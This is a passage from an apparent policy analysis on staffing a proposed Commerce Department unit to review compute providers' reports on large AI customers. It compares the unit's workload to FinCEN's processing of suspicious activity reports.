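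All of this requires people who can understand the reports. Egan and Heim want a new Commerce Department unit with AI expertise, and suggest that it investigate some large customers itself. The software group BSA warned that Commerce would probably need many new employees just to review providers' annual certifications of their identity checks, most of which would contain nothing new.

FinCEN is a poor guide to how many staff such a unit would need. The 2024 federal budget included funding for 350 FinCEN staff, according to Egan and Heim. The bureau received 4.7 million SARs that fiscal year, or more than 13,000 per person. It can operate with so few staff because hundreds of other agencies search the database for their own cases, whereas Commerce would be the main reader of most compute reports. In the example, a team of three officials could read all 600 quarterly reports on large customers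 in less than half a year. If the provider instead filed a report for each of its 48,000 alerts, the same team could read about 3 percent of them.
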